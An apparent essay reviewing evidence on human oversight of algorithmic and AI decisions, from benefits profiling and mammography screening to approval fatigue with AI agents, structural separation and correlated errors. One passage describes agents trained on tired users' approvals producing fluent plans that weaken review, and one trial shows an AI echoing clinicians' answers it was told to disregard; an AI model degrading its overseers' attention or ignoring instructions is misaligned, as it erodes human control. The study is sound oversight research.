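In 2014, Polish job centres began using a computer to sort unemployed people into three categories, which determined what help each person could receive. Clerks could change the category, but *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz, 2015) found that they did so in 0.58% of cases. The government abolished the system in 2019 because Poland's Constitutional Tribunal had ruled the year before that the rules on profiling belonged in an act of parliament, not a ministerial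 regulation. The clerks' power to change results played no part in the decision.

Spanish police use a program called VioGén to estimate the danger to women who report violence by a partner. Officers can raise its rating, but they have kept it unchanged in about 95% of cases. Satariano and Toll Pifarré (2024), in the New York Times article *An Algorithm Told Police She Was Safe. Then Her Husband Killed Her*, cite a judicial review of 98 killings of women whom the police had assessed with the program. In 55 of them, the rating had been negligible or low. Many fatal underestimates therefore went uncorrected even though officers could raise the rating. The killings do not prove that officers would have rated the women more accurately without the program, and most women with low ratings were not killed. Police began using a revised version in January 2025.

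A low share of changed outputs can be misleading, because reviewers would also change few outputs from a very accurate machine. The Cigna figure is stronger evidence than the other two because it measures the time available for review.

### Were the reviewers badly supported?

Defenders of human oversight reasonably object that much of this evidence comes from reviewers who were poorly equipped for the job. Cigna's doctors had about a second per claim, Green and Chen's participants had no legal training, and the students at ETH had a few lines of text. Failure under these conditions doesn't show that human review can't work. On this view, the remedy is to keep reviewers inside the pipeline and give them the time, training and information they need.

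Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) make the most detailed recent case for such support in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. They write about AI agents, programs that carry out a task in many steps, such as editing files or making payments, and ask the user to approve some of those steps. The user has to pursue their own goal, judge each request and keep track of the whole plan, while the agent produces material faster than anyone can read it. Many users end up approving requests without paying close attention, which is known as "approval fatigue".

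Mitchell and colleagues also describe how poor review could make an AI system worse. Developers often treat a user's approval as a sign of success and train later versions on it. A tired user approves plans that are fluent and easy to skim, so training rewards such plans, which make the next user less attentive. If this happens, an ineffective reviewer's approvals make future errors harder to see. They present this loop as a possibility, and their paper contains no new measurements.

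Mitchell and colleagues recommend that developers have the agent stop before consequential steps and ask the user questions, such as what evidence would change their mind. Agents should present related actions together, and software should check whatever needs no judgement, so that people save their attention for the rest. Employers should schedule breaks, rotate staff, drop targets that reward volume and have people regularly do the underlying work without AI. They could also watch for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, although Mitchell and colleagues admit that this is a form of workplace surveillance.

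The paper responds to the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. It argues that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while a long plan is still running. The paper partly agrees with a second objection, that better explanations and logs will solve the problem, but argues that no interface can make up for exhausted staff or an employer who rewards speed.

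The paper also recommends that employers choose overseers who do not benefit from approval, which is already a step towards structural separation. It supports the claim that reviewers need better conditions but does not show that those conditions would be enough.

### Measured gains from explanations, training and lighter loads

Explanations of the AI's output are the most popular form of support for reviewers, but the results are mixed at best. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant difference in performance between experiments that provided explanations and those that did not. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment* describes an experiment in which 228 experienced evaluators screened entries to an innovation challenge at MIT. Some worked without AI, some received a recommendation to pass or reject, and some received the recommendation with a written rationale. The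 rationale made the recommendation more persuasive but did not make decisions more accurate.

*Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) reports an experiment in which participants made 40 rounds of decisions with AI advice. For the first 20 rounds, they had information about education and experience. For the other 20, they also had information about personality fit, and the researchers told them explicitly that the AI did not have it. Showing people the AI's reasoning increased their trust and crowded out their own knowledge. This weakens the strongest case for adding a reviewer, which is that a caseworker may know what the file leaves out. She may use less of that knowledge once she has seen a good explanation of the AI's advice.

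Explanations can help reviewers when they make an answer easy to check. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, ran five experiments with 731 people who solved mazes with the help of a simulated AI. People accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation made checking much easier than solving the maze themselves. A path drawn through a maze is easy to verify because anyone can see whether it crosses a wall, but a statement that an applicant has a high risk of fraud gives a reviewer nothing similar to check. A highlighted contradiction between two payslips might, so a benefits office could reasonably start with explanations of that kind.

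Training also has a measured benefit, though a limited one. Skitka, Mosier and colleagues (2000), in *Automation Bias and Errors*, trained people about automation bias before a simulated flight task. The training reduced errors from following a wrong instruction from the system, but not errors from missing a problem the system had failed to report. Adding a second crew member reduced neither kind. In Amsterdam's case, training might help an employee reject a false flag, but it would do less to help them catch an application that the system should have flagged and did not.

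The best evidence on workload comes from alerts in doctors' software, where the usual failure is ignoring the software. *Effects of Workload, Work Complexity, and Repeated Alerts on Alert Fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) studied 112 primary care clinicians. The more reminders clinicians received per visit, the less likely they were to accept one, especially if the reminders were repeats. The number of patients they saw made no clear difference. Removing pointless prompts may therefore keep reviewers more attentive than cutting their caseload would, at least if they already have a realistic amount of time for each case, unlike a doctor who had 1.2 seconds per claim.

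Expertise is not always a dependable protection against an AI's errors. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), 20 professionals used the same AI agent for a data-science hiring test while thinking aloud. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions, and experts more often worked slowly so they could break the task down and scrutinise the output. But The Transmitter reports that when 50 professional readers of mammograms used computer-aided detection, the six most skilled became significantly worse at finding difficult cancers. Neely (2026), in *A human in the loop is not a control*, recounts that 48 physicians using a heart-sound classifier became less accurate when researchers secretly made it unreliable.

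Support helps reviewers, though each measured gain is narrow. The successful measures made particular errors easier to see or resist, but none gave reviewers a general ability to tell when the machine was wrong.

### Skill that fades

Reviewers also need lasting support, because their skills can fade. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called it an irony of automation that the more a system does by itself, the less practice its operators get, and the less prepared they are for the rare occasions when they have to step in. Mitchell and colleagues write that "oversight degrades the overseer". The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* gives the example of a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts. The lawyer may eventually lose the ability to notice when a clause is missing, which is the kind of error that is hardest to see in a finished draft.

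The example is plausible but hypothetical, and there is less measured evidence than the confident tone of this literature suggests. The most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths on the screen. It compares 1,443 examinations that doctors performed without the AI, some in the three months before its introduction and some in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

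A drop of six percentage points within a few months among experienced doctors is alarming if the AI caused it. But the study was observational, and the two groups of patients may have differed in ways the researchers could not adjust for. The doctors were also still performing examinations, and reviewers who only approve a machine's findings would presumably lose more skill.

Mitchell and colleagues also cite a finding of weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. That finding does not show that a benefits reviewer will miss more errors next year. A good test would measure how well the same reviewers decide cases alone, before and after a few years of checking the machine's decisions. Regular practice without the machine is still a sensible precaution, because the burden is small compared with the harm it might prevent, and it would also produce the missing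 data.

### Agreement with a machine that is right

Most of the figures in this section measure how often reviewers agree with a machine, which is not a failure when the machine is right. Suppose software raises 100 flags for clots and 12 are false. A department that rejects 12 flags might have caught all the false ones, or it might have rejected 12 real clots and accepted all the false ones. The rejection rate is 12% either way. The fall from 30% to 12% in the radiology study could therefore be an improvement, a decline or a mixture of the two, and only an independent check of the disputed scans could show which.

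The Anthropic experiment has a similar limit. According to *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家, 55% of the analyses that people completed without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those completed with it. The median time was also shorter with AI, at 65 minutes rather than 90. This was apparently not a randomised comparison, so the AI may not account for all of the difference. But an expert who lets an agent choose between two reasonable measures of crop yield, and avoids a serious coding error as a result, may be better off overall. The danger is greater for the cooperative than for the individual analyst, because if it hires five analysts to check one another and all five use the same agent, they may all give it the agent's opinion.

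The experiments that scored people against known answers avoid this problem, and they are the strongest evidence that reviewers often fail to tell good outputs from bad. But they mostly compare a person who has seen the output with a person or a machine working alone. They do not compare an added reviewer with someone who had different evidence or handled different cases, and the case for structural separation depends on that comparison.

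## What counts as separating people from the pipeline

Structural separation means arranging roles, information or routes so that a person reaches a judgement without using anything produced by the pipeline they have to check or replace, such as a score, a summary or a shortlist. The person may still use computers. A caseworker who looks up an applicant's earnings in the tax office's database is separate from her office's scoring model, as long as the model did not choose the figure for her.

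The name covers a family of proposals by different authors, most of whom use other terms, and it already has a settled meaning in competition law. The proposals all change the reviewer's situation instead of asking the reviewer to be more careful, a preference much older than AI.

### Accounting and competition law

Accountants call their version the separation, or segregation, of duties. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending, sets the rules for federal agencies. Its *Federal Internal Control Standards* tell managers to consider giving different people authority over transactions, custody of assets and responsibility for the accounts. An employee with all three duties could approve a false payment, take the money and hide the theft in the books. If different people hold these duties, the thief needs an accomplice. GAO acknowledges that separation cannot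 rule out collusion, and that an agency with too few staff will need other controls.

Competition lawyers face a similar choice when one company owns an electricity grid and also sells power over it, because the company has a reason to give rival sellers poor access. A regulator can order it to treat them fairly, which is a behavioural remedy, or make it give up one of the two businesses, which is a structural one. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council concerning Structural Separation in Regulated Industries* (2001) observes that behavioural rules leave the company's incentive in place, so the company can still lower the quality of access or use legal procedures to delay it. Keeping separate accounts may not remove the incentive either. But the OECD also asks governments to weigh the costs of separation, because an integrated company is sometimes more efficient. The line between the two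 kinds of remedy can also blur. Thomas Wilson, writing about mergers on a competition law blog, notes that authorities often combine them.

In both fields, a structural measure changes the arrangement instead of relying on a promise to behave well. Amsterdam's written warning against trusting its model too much was a behavioural measure, while the British decision to hide the risk rating from staff was structural.

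The comparison is imperfect because both older practices guard against bad motives, whereas a caseworker who confirms a wrongful refusal usually gains nothing by it. She can make the same mistake as the machine simply because both use the same record. An organisation therefore has to separate what people know as well as their interests. This is harder to verify, because a staff chart shows who reports to whom but not what influenced their opinions.

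### Information, cases and roles

The invented benefits office could separate its caseworkers from the machine in three ways.

| What the office separates | How it would work | What the pipeline may still determine |
|---|---|---|
| Information | A caseworker decides from the applicant's documents without seeing the machine's recommendation | Which applications and documents she receives |
| Cases | Caseworkers alone decide some applications, and the machine alone decides the others | Which applications count as suitable for the machine |
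| Role | Someone outside the claims department studies the results and can order changes | The figures that person studies |

The last column shows why one form of separation may need another. Suppose the office reserves unusual applications for people but uses the model to identify them. If the model wrongly classifies an unusual application as routine, the applicant will never reach a caseworker. A rule that lets applicants ask for a human decision would avoid this problem, because it does not depend on how the model classifies the application.

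To separate roles, an organisation must distinguish the person who uses a system from the person who oversees it. *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) makes this distinction and notes that the operator may be an ordinary user with no oversight duties. When an organisation has nobody else to appoint, the employee who runs the process must also oversee it. For such cases, Baum and Laux propose an independent overseer at a higher level, who looks for patterns across many decisions or checks compliance with the rules. They also suggest that the system show the employee where her judgement differs from an independent benchmark. Unlike the higher-level review, this might help the applicant whose case she is deciding.

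### A separate route, or no pretence of one

All these arrangements give a person a route of their own. An organisation can also separate people from the pipeline by removing a reviewer who has no influence and telling applicants that a machine decides.

Brennan-Marquez and colleagues describe two remedies for systems that appear to involve a human but in effect do not. If full automation is acceptable, the remedy is to make it visible, as laws do when they require chatbots to identify themselves. If it is not, someone has to put a human back, and even those who agree on that may dispute which human, at what point and with what powers. This also costs money and goes against the interests of whoever paid for the automation. An organisation free to choose will therefore be tempted to remove the reviewer even where applicants need a real one.

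Removing a nominal reviewer ends the false impression that a person is in control, but it gives nobody control. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control over AI, gives the example of military officers who approved the outputs of AI targeting systems in as little as twenty seconds, mainly to confirm a demographic characteristic. Calling those approvals human control could discourage people from demanding a proper check. But removing the officers would be a poor remedy, since even a cursory look might occasionally prevent a killing. Removal makes more sense if errors are reversible and a person elsewhere hears appeals using their own evidence.

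The new description also has to be accurate. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues point out that people who believe software moderates a social network will blame automation for human moderators' mistakes. A benefits office that said its decisions were automated while its staff still changed some of them would misdirect complaints in the same way.

### Approval gates and separate software

A compulsory approval step differs from structural separation, though the two are easy to confuse, partly because the vocabulary overlaps. In *LERA*, for example, Liu (2026) proposes a design for automated systems whose first principle is the "structural separation of judgment and execution". Liu objects that most systems act unless someone stops them, and that staff can skip an approval or record it afterwards when time is short. LERA reverses this default. One layer judges whether an action may go ahead, and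 a gate blocks every route to the action until it receives that layer's signal. Liu compares the gate to a circuit breaker, which carries no current until someone closes it.

Such a gate is a safeguard against a machine acting alone, and Liu accepts that it slows action. However, it does not change what the person knows. Liu does not specify who should judge, allows algorithmic analysis to contribute to the judgement, and is concerned with the judgement's authority rather than its quality. The Cigna doctors who signed denials after 1.2 seconds would have released the action just as effectively as doctors who had read the patients' files. Liu could reply that such a signature is not a judgement, but the gate would receive the same signal. Baum and Laux point out more generally that two people in the same causal position can differ in whether they form their judgements independently of the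 system or through it.

Software engineers also use "separate" to mean moving approval steps out of individual applications. Developers of AI agents usually write these steps into each application, so the rules for consulting a person vary from one to the next. In *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows*, Cheng and Cheng (2026) move the steps into a shared component. When an agent sends a request, the component finds a suitable person, contacts them by email or chat, and returns their answer. An organisation can then apply the same approval rules everywhere and keep a single record for auditors.

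The reviewer's independence depends on where the facts come from, and Cheng and Cheng allow two sources. If the agent supplies the facts, a reviewer deciding whether to approve a refund may see only the agent's account of the customer's order. If the component fetches the order from the company's records, the reviewer has some evidence that the agent did not write. Even then, the request includes a proposed action and criteria for approving it.

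Cheng and Cheng also suggest that when people repeatedly approve similar actions, the organisation may be able to automate those actions safely. This inference requires attentive reviewers, because a tired reviewer who approves everything will also make it look as if the actions don't need checking.

### Hard cases

The DWP hides the model's part in a referral from the staff who review benefit advances, which comes much closer to separating information than the Municipality of Amsterdam did with its labelled applications. The concealment also makes the reviewers' decisions a better test of the model. The department found that the model was about three times as effective as random selection at identifying fraud risk. If staff had known which requests the model had picked, they might have rejected more of them because they trusted it. The concealment may be imperfect, though, because a sensible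 employee will suspect every file if the randomly chosen requests that the department mixes in are rare.

The British arrangement does not separate the cases, because the model still decides whose requests receive extra scrutiny. According to the DWP's fairness assessment, the model was more likely to refer non-UK nationals than UK nationals, but staff were equally likely to reject a referred request from either group. Suppose that two groups each make 1,000 requests, that the model refers 100 from one group and 50 from the other, and that staff reject a fifth of the referrals in each. The staff have treated both groups alike, but 80 people in one group have waited for a review that they passed, compared with 40 in the other, and no reviewer could detect this imbalance from a single file.

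*We forced the DWP to explain its benefits fraud algorithm*, by the campaign group Foxglove, describes a similar arrangement. Foxglove learned after three years that caseworkers did not see the algorithm's risk scores and received a random mix of high-scoring and low-scoring cases. It concluded that the algorithm did not influence the outcome of their reviews. Hiding the scores is good evidence for that conclusion, but it would not show that an algorithm treats people fairly if the algorithm also chose whom to review, as the advances model does.

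A reviewer who reads a machine-written summary is not separate from the machine, even if she sees no score or recommendation, because the summary already involves a choice about what matters. An applicant's payslips might show that she earns most of her income every summer, and a summary that mentions only "irregular earnings" would hide the pattern that explains them. Baum and Laux would count a judgement as independent if the person could in principle have formed it by other means. The reviewer might pass that test as long as someone had attached the payslips. This seems too generous, because a reviewer who never opens them knows only what the summary contains. A better test is which evidence she actually used. Having a different program write the summary would help only if the two programs tended to overlook different things.

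Someone who decides alone after months of working with the system is harder to classify. Baum and Laux give the example of a clinician who oversees an early-warning system in intensive care and gradually adopts its way of recognising danger, so that the system influences her even when she overrides it. They treat this dependence as a matter of degree. It is clearest in a surgeon who can see the boundaries between tissues only through a computer overlay, and less clear in an analyst whose intuitions have developed around a predictive model.

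If such a clinician now works without the system's output, the arrangement satisfies the definition, but her judgement may be less independent than it appears. Learning from the system is not itself a fault, since she may have picked up a genuine warning sign, but she may also have learned to overlook what the system misses. A hospital could test for this by giving her cases that the system got wrong and comparing her answers with those of equally experienced colleagues who had never used it.

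### Competence, time and authority

A person who judges independently can still be wrong. Suppose a caseworker in the invented office decides all 8,000 routine applications without seeing the machine's answers, and her errors are unrelated to the machine's. With error rates of 10% for her and 2% for the machine, they would disagree about 928 applications, and the machine would be right about 784 of them. On the 2,000 unusual applications, they would disagree about 472, and she would be right about 306. The office can use these disagreements to find applications to recheck, but it can't tell from them who is right. If it always used her answer, it would make five times as many errors on routine applications as the machine would alone.

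If she had one minute per application instead of twelve, and no score, she would be making an independent guess. Authority is also required. An outside auditor who finds that a threshold is too low cannot help anyone if managers can ignore the finding. Baum and Laux accept that the right position is usually necessary for effective oversight but not sufficient.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* likewise treats competence and authority as requirements in their own right. It recommends training overseers on cases in which the system is known to be wrong, and protecting their careers when their overrides slow the work. It also recommends showing them the system's confidence, main reasons and limits when they decide. That conflicts with separating information, which means withholding those things. An office could reduce the conflict by having the caseworker record her own decision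 before she sees the machine's answer and reasons.

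## Having people judge before or without seeing the machine's answer

The benefit of having a caseworker decide without seeing the machine's answer depends on how often both are wrong about the same applicant.

### Errors that coincide

In the invented benefits office, let p be the machine's error rate of 5%, q the unaided caseworker's 10%, and r the correlation between the two sets of errors. The correlation is 0 when the errors are unrelated, and it rises the more often they fall on the same applications. The share of applications that both get wrong is:

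pq + r√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q))

Chance alone would produce an overlap of pq = 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005, or 50 applications. The square root is √(0.05 × 0.95 × 0.10 × 0.90), or about 0.0654. If r is 0.5, the formula adds half of that, about 0.0327, which raises the shared errors to 3.77% of applications, or 377.

Each application has only two possible answers, so the caseworker and the machine disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong. The number of disagreements is their total errors minus twice the errors they share. That gives 500 + 1,000 − 100 = 1,400 if the errors are unrelated, and 500 + 1,000 − 754 = 746 if r is 0.5.

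| | r = 0 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both wrong | 50 | 377 |
| Only the machine wrong | 450 | 123 |
| Only the caseworker wrong | 950 | 623 |
| Disagreements to settle | 1,400 | 746 |

The office in the right-hand column has more than seven times as many errors that nobody will notice, though a manager might welcome its lower number of disagreements. With these error rates, r cannot exceed about 0.69. At that value, the caseworker makes all 500 of the machine's mistakes and another 500 of her own, so her separate judgement cannot catch any of the machine's mistakes.

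A disagreement doesn't show who is wrong, so the office needs another judge to settle it, and that judge also makes mistakes. If the judge is wrong in 10% of disputes and the errors are unrelated (r = 0), the office makes 50 + 140 = 190 wrong decisions, compared with 500 for the machine alone. When r is 0.5, it makes 377 + 75 = 452, which is only slightly better than the machine. A 10% error rate is optimistic, since disputed applications are probably harder than average. The office does better than the machine alone only if the judge is wrong in fewer than 32% of disputes when r is 0, or fewer than about 16% when r is 0.5.

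The staff of a working office don't know its r, because when the caseworker and the machine make the same error, their answers match. To estimate r, someone would have to recheck a sample of the applications on which the two agreed, preferably with evidence that neither had used.

### Counting the same evidence twice

People who see the machine's answer have to decide how much it adds to what they already know. If they count it as new evidence when it rests on the same facts, they make a mistake called correlation neglect. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each flag 70% of the people who have it and 1% of those who don't. A patient with one flag has a 6.5% chance of being ill, and a second, independent flag raises the chance to 83.1%. But if both flags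 come from the same ambiguous X-ray and always agree, the AI's flag adds nothing and the chance is still 6.5%. A doctor who takes it as confirmation will be fairly sure the patient is ill, though the patient very probably isn't.

Amin and colleagues turn this into a general model. They treat the evidence about a case as a pool of separate clues, some of which the person has and some of which the AI has. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. The strength of evidence, τ, is its precision, meaning the reciprocal of its variance. Background knowledge has strength τ₀, the person's evidence τ_H and the AI's evidence τ_A, and T is the sum of the three. Someone who ignores the overlap makes an average squared error of:

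1/T + 2λτ_A/T²

The first term is the error she would make if none of the evidence overlapped, and the second is the error that overlap adds. The error is 1/(τ₀ + τ_H) for the person alone and 1/(τ₀ + τ_A) for the AI alone. The table applies these formulas to a person whose evidence is as strong as her background knowledge. The figures give the strength of the AI's evidence as a multiple of hers.

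| Share of the AI's clues she already has | She does best alone | She does best with the AI | The AI does best alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | never | below 2.19 | above 2.19 |
| 60% | below 0.40 | 0.40 to 1.21 | above 1.21 |
| 85% | below 1 | never | above 1 |

If less than half of the AI's evidence is redundant, its advice always improves on what the person would do alone, although a strong enough AI does even better without her. If more than half is redundant, advice from a weak AI makes her judgments worse, because she counts much of the same evidence twice and learns little that is new. When the overlap is very high, the two should never work together. An ideal reasoner who knew the overlap would never do worse after seeing the AI's answer, so all the harm in the model comes from how the person combines the evidence. Amin and colleagues conclude that developers should train AI to predict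 what people miss. In the benefits office, a more accurate AI that uses the same payslips as the caseworker might help her less than a mediocre one that uses records she never sees.

Some of the same researchers then compared a similar model with real behaviour in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026). They used data on 315 online workers who answered multiple-choice questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning. The workers recorded an answer and their confidence in it, saw a response from one of two AI models, and then gave a final answer. Their accuracy rose from 61% to 82%. Workers who used the stronger AI, GPT-4o, reached 85%, but GPT-4o alone scored 88%. With the weaker one, Llama-3.1-8b, workers were about as accurate as the AI alone.

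The data did not fit complete correlation neglect. The more obvious problem was distrust, since workers gave the AI's evidence only about a quarter of the weight it deserved. When GPT-4o contradicted their first answer, they followed it 70% of the time. A simulated rule that picked whichever answer was more likely to be correct followed it 92% of the time and raised accuracy by 2.6 percentage points. But the same rule made decisions with Llama slightly worse, apparently because the workers, unlike the rule, could judge Llama's reasoning.

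In the model, distrust of the AI also gives some protection against double-counting. If someone ignores the overlap entirely but discounts the AI as heavily as these workers did, its advice can harm her judgment only when more than about 86% of its evidence is redundant. The estimated overlap was only 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama, so the experiment was a weak test of correlation neglect. The evidence used by a caseworker and a model that read the same file would probably overlap much more.

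### Two blind readings and an arbitrator

Many European breast screening programmes already separate judgements, as the benefits office might. Two radiologists read each mammogram without knowing the other's opinion, and if they disagree, the case goes to other readers or a joint discussion for a decision. Researchers have tested replacing one of the readers with software.

*Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023) reports such a trial, with 55,581 women at a Stockholm hospital. Two radiologists and an AI system read every mammogram separately. If any of the three flagged a mammogram as abnormal, two radiologists discussed the images and decided whether to recall the woman for further tests. Because all three had read every mammogram, the researchers could work out what each combination of readers would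 have found. The recall rates in the table come from a later review, *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026).

| Initial readers | Cancers found | Women recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 250 | 2.93% |
| One radiologist and the AI | 261 | 2.80% |
| The AI alone | 246 | 1.55% |
| Two radiologists and the AI | 269 | 3.1% |

Replacing one of the two radiologists with the AI therefore slightly increased the number of cancers found without increasing the number of women recalled. The AI flagged 19 cancers that both radiologists had passed as normal, and the radiologists flagged 23 that the AI had passed. This suggests that the errors of the radiologists and the AI were far from perfectly correlated. The Danish study *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms* (2023) similarly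 found that an AI system and the first human reader detected different cancers even when they were equally accurate.

Neither result gives a value for r. In the Stockholm trial, women whom all three readers passed as normal had no further tests, so the count leaves out cancers that everyone missed. The small gain is also partly due to the AI's threshold, which the researchers had set at a level where, in older data, the AI and one radiologist found 2% more cancers than two radiologists. Only the initial readings were blind, because the radiologists in the discussion saw the AI's score and the areas it had marked.

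That last step matters a great deal. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) took mammograms from two London screening centres and replaced the second reader's historical opinion with that of Google's software. They then asked 22 human readers, working in pairs, to arbitrate. The analysis covered 45,602 women and more than three years of follow-up, so the researchers could count cancers that the original readers had missed, including interval cancers, which cause symptoms between screening rounds.

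Before arbitration, the human reader and the AI together had flagged 32% of the interval cancers, compared with 15% for two human readers. After arbitration, the figures were 9% and 6%. The arbitrators overruled the AI on 93 women who had cancer or were later diagnosed with it. They had some reason to doubt the AI, because it had marked the wrong place in 36 of the 84 cases where the researchers knew the tumour's location. Arbitration also raised the share of healthy women who were correctly not recalled from 88% to 97%, avoiding roughly 3,900 needless recalls.

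The AI arrangement was at least as accurate as two human readers by the study's standard, but most of the additional cancers the software flagged were dismissed at arbitration. In benefits-office terms, independent reading produced useful disagreements, but the further judge resolved many of them wrongly.

Simulations can miss the effect of arbitration. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) simulated replacing the second reader with the same version of the software and found that cancer detection increased by 17.7%. Warren and colleagues, who used real arbitrators, found no significant difference in detection. The two studies used different sets of mammograms, so arbitration may not explain the whole gap. Sossavi and colleagues pooled earlier studies of AI as an independent reader, most of them simulations, and found that detection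 stayed about the same while the effect on recalls varied widely.

Arbitration also offsets some of the time saved. In the London study, initial human readings fell by half, but arbitrations rose by 53%. Warren and colleagues estimate a net saving of 40% in reading time, assuming an arbitration takes five times as long as a single reading.

A hospital can also have two people read each scan first, then use the machine to check for anything they missed. *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection* (2023) describes a programme in which software checked about 29,000 mammograms after the usual double reading and sent some of them for another human review. The programme found 24 more cancers and recalled 70 more women. The first two readers' judgements stay independent of the machine, but the extra check adds work and does not catch errors that the readers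 and the machine share.

### Trials in which AI sorts or marks the images

Other screening trials are sometimes cited as evidence for AI as a "second reader", although they tested other uses of AI. In the Swedish MASAI trial, AI determined whether one or two radiologists would read a mammogram and marked suspicious areas for them, so the radiologists did not judge independently of it.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on a trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening with AI or to ordinary double reading. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other, a difference that could be due to chance. Screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, with the same rate of false alarms. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence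 in Screening Mammography* (Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AI group needed 44% fewer readings.

MASAI is a large randomised trial, so it is stronger evidence than a simulation or a reanalysis of old mammograms. It supports an arrangement without blind reading, so independence is not the only way to get good results from people and AI together. However, the trial compared AI support with two human readers, not with one human and one AI reading blind, and it doesn't show what would happen if the software began to fail.

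### Judging first with freedom to revise

In blind double reading, neither reader makes the final decision on a disputed case. Another procedure needs only one person, who records a judgement, looks at the machine's answer and then decides whether to change their mind. Researchers call this a cognitive forcing technique, because it makes people think before they see a suggestion. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos reported in 2021 that such techniques can reduce over-reliance on AI, but two trials with doctors, both published in 2026, found no benefit from judging first.

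Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, had 70 American clinicians diagnose written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Clinicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%, and those who gave their own first scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the group that saw the AI's analysis first scored significantly higher, by about 9 percentage points. Both groups beat the 75% that clinicians scored without AI, but neither beat the AI alone.

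In this trial, the AI also lost its independence. Clinicians who judged first pasted their answers into the system along with the case, and the researchers instructed the AI to disregard those answers. Even so, in a sample of these cases, all three of the clinician's diagnoses reappeared in the AI's analysis 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI went first. An office that wants two independent opinions therefore has to take equal care to hide the caseworker's decision and the machine's from each other.

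The heart-sound experiment mentioned earlier, from *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026), produced a more worrying result. The paper describes its 48 participants as physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. Each participant classified 40 recordings as normal or abnormal by listening to them and looking at a visual display of the sound. Half saw the AI's answer before the recording. The other half first classified the recording and rated their confidence, then saw the AI's answer and could revise their own.

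The researchers told everyone that the AI had been 96% accurate in testing, but they had edited its answers so that it was right in 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the ten after that, and none of the last ten. In the last ten, they also paired each sound with the display from a different recording, as an extra sign that something was badly wrong.

Average accuracy with the AI fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the last block, participants who judged first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first, although Schlicker and colleagues had predicted that judging first would help people resist wrong answers. Afterwards, only 6 of the 48 participants mentioned without prompting that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 said they had noticed.

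The experiment is better evidence that judging first failed to help than that it did harm. The gap between the groups was little more than one recording per person, and results varied so much between individuals that the difference in the last block, taken alone, could be due to chance. The statistically significant finding is that the two groups' results changed differently over the four blocks. All participants also went through the blocks in the same order, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the wrong answers from that of the mismatched displays.

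Participants' first answers, given before they saw the AI's, were about as accurate in the last block as at the start, but some participants then abandoned correct answers. Their confidence in their first answers also fell, and did so sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that repeated disagreement with a supposedly excellent system led people to doubt themselves.

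This was reasonable given what the participants had been told. Suppose a physician knows she is right about 75% of the time and believes the AI is right 96% of the time. If they disagree and their errors are unrelated, the chance that the AI is right is (0.96 × 0.25) ÷ (0.96 × 0.25 + 0.04 × 0.75), or 89%, so she should usually change her answer. Her mistake was to believe a figure that was no longer true, and the procedure gave her no feedback that could have corrected it. Judging first keeps the machine from influencing her first judgement, but it can still influence her final decision if she is allowed to change her answer afterwards.

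Someone else could still have found the fault by looking at the recorded answers. If the physician is again right 75% of the time, and the physician's errors are unrelated to the AI's, the two would disagree on about 30% of recordings in the first block and 75% in the last, where the AI was always wrong. Someone comparing the first answers with the AI's across many physicians would notice the jump quickly, even though hardly any of the individual physicians did. A hospital that adopts the procedure should therefore keep and monitor the first answers, not just the final ones, because they are the most independent evidence it has about the system.

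### Releasing information in stages

Forensic laboratories have a stricter way to protect a first judgement. After the Madrid train bombings in 2004, an automated FBI search returned the fingerprints of Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer, as one of several possible matches for a print on a bag of detonators. FBI examiners declared a match, and the authorities held Mayfield for two weeks, until Spanish police identified another man. The US Justice Department's inspector general later concluded that the examiners had begun to find features in the unclear crime-scene print because they had seen them in Mayfield's prints. The colleagues who verified the match knew what the first examiner had decided, so their agreement added little evidence that the match was correct.

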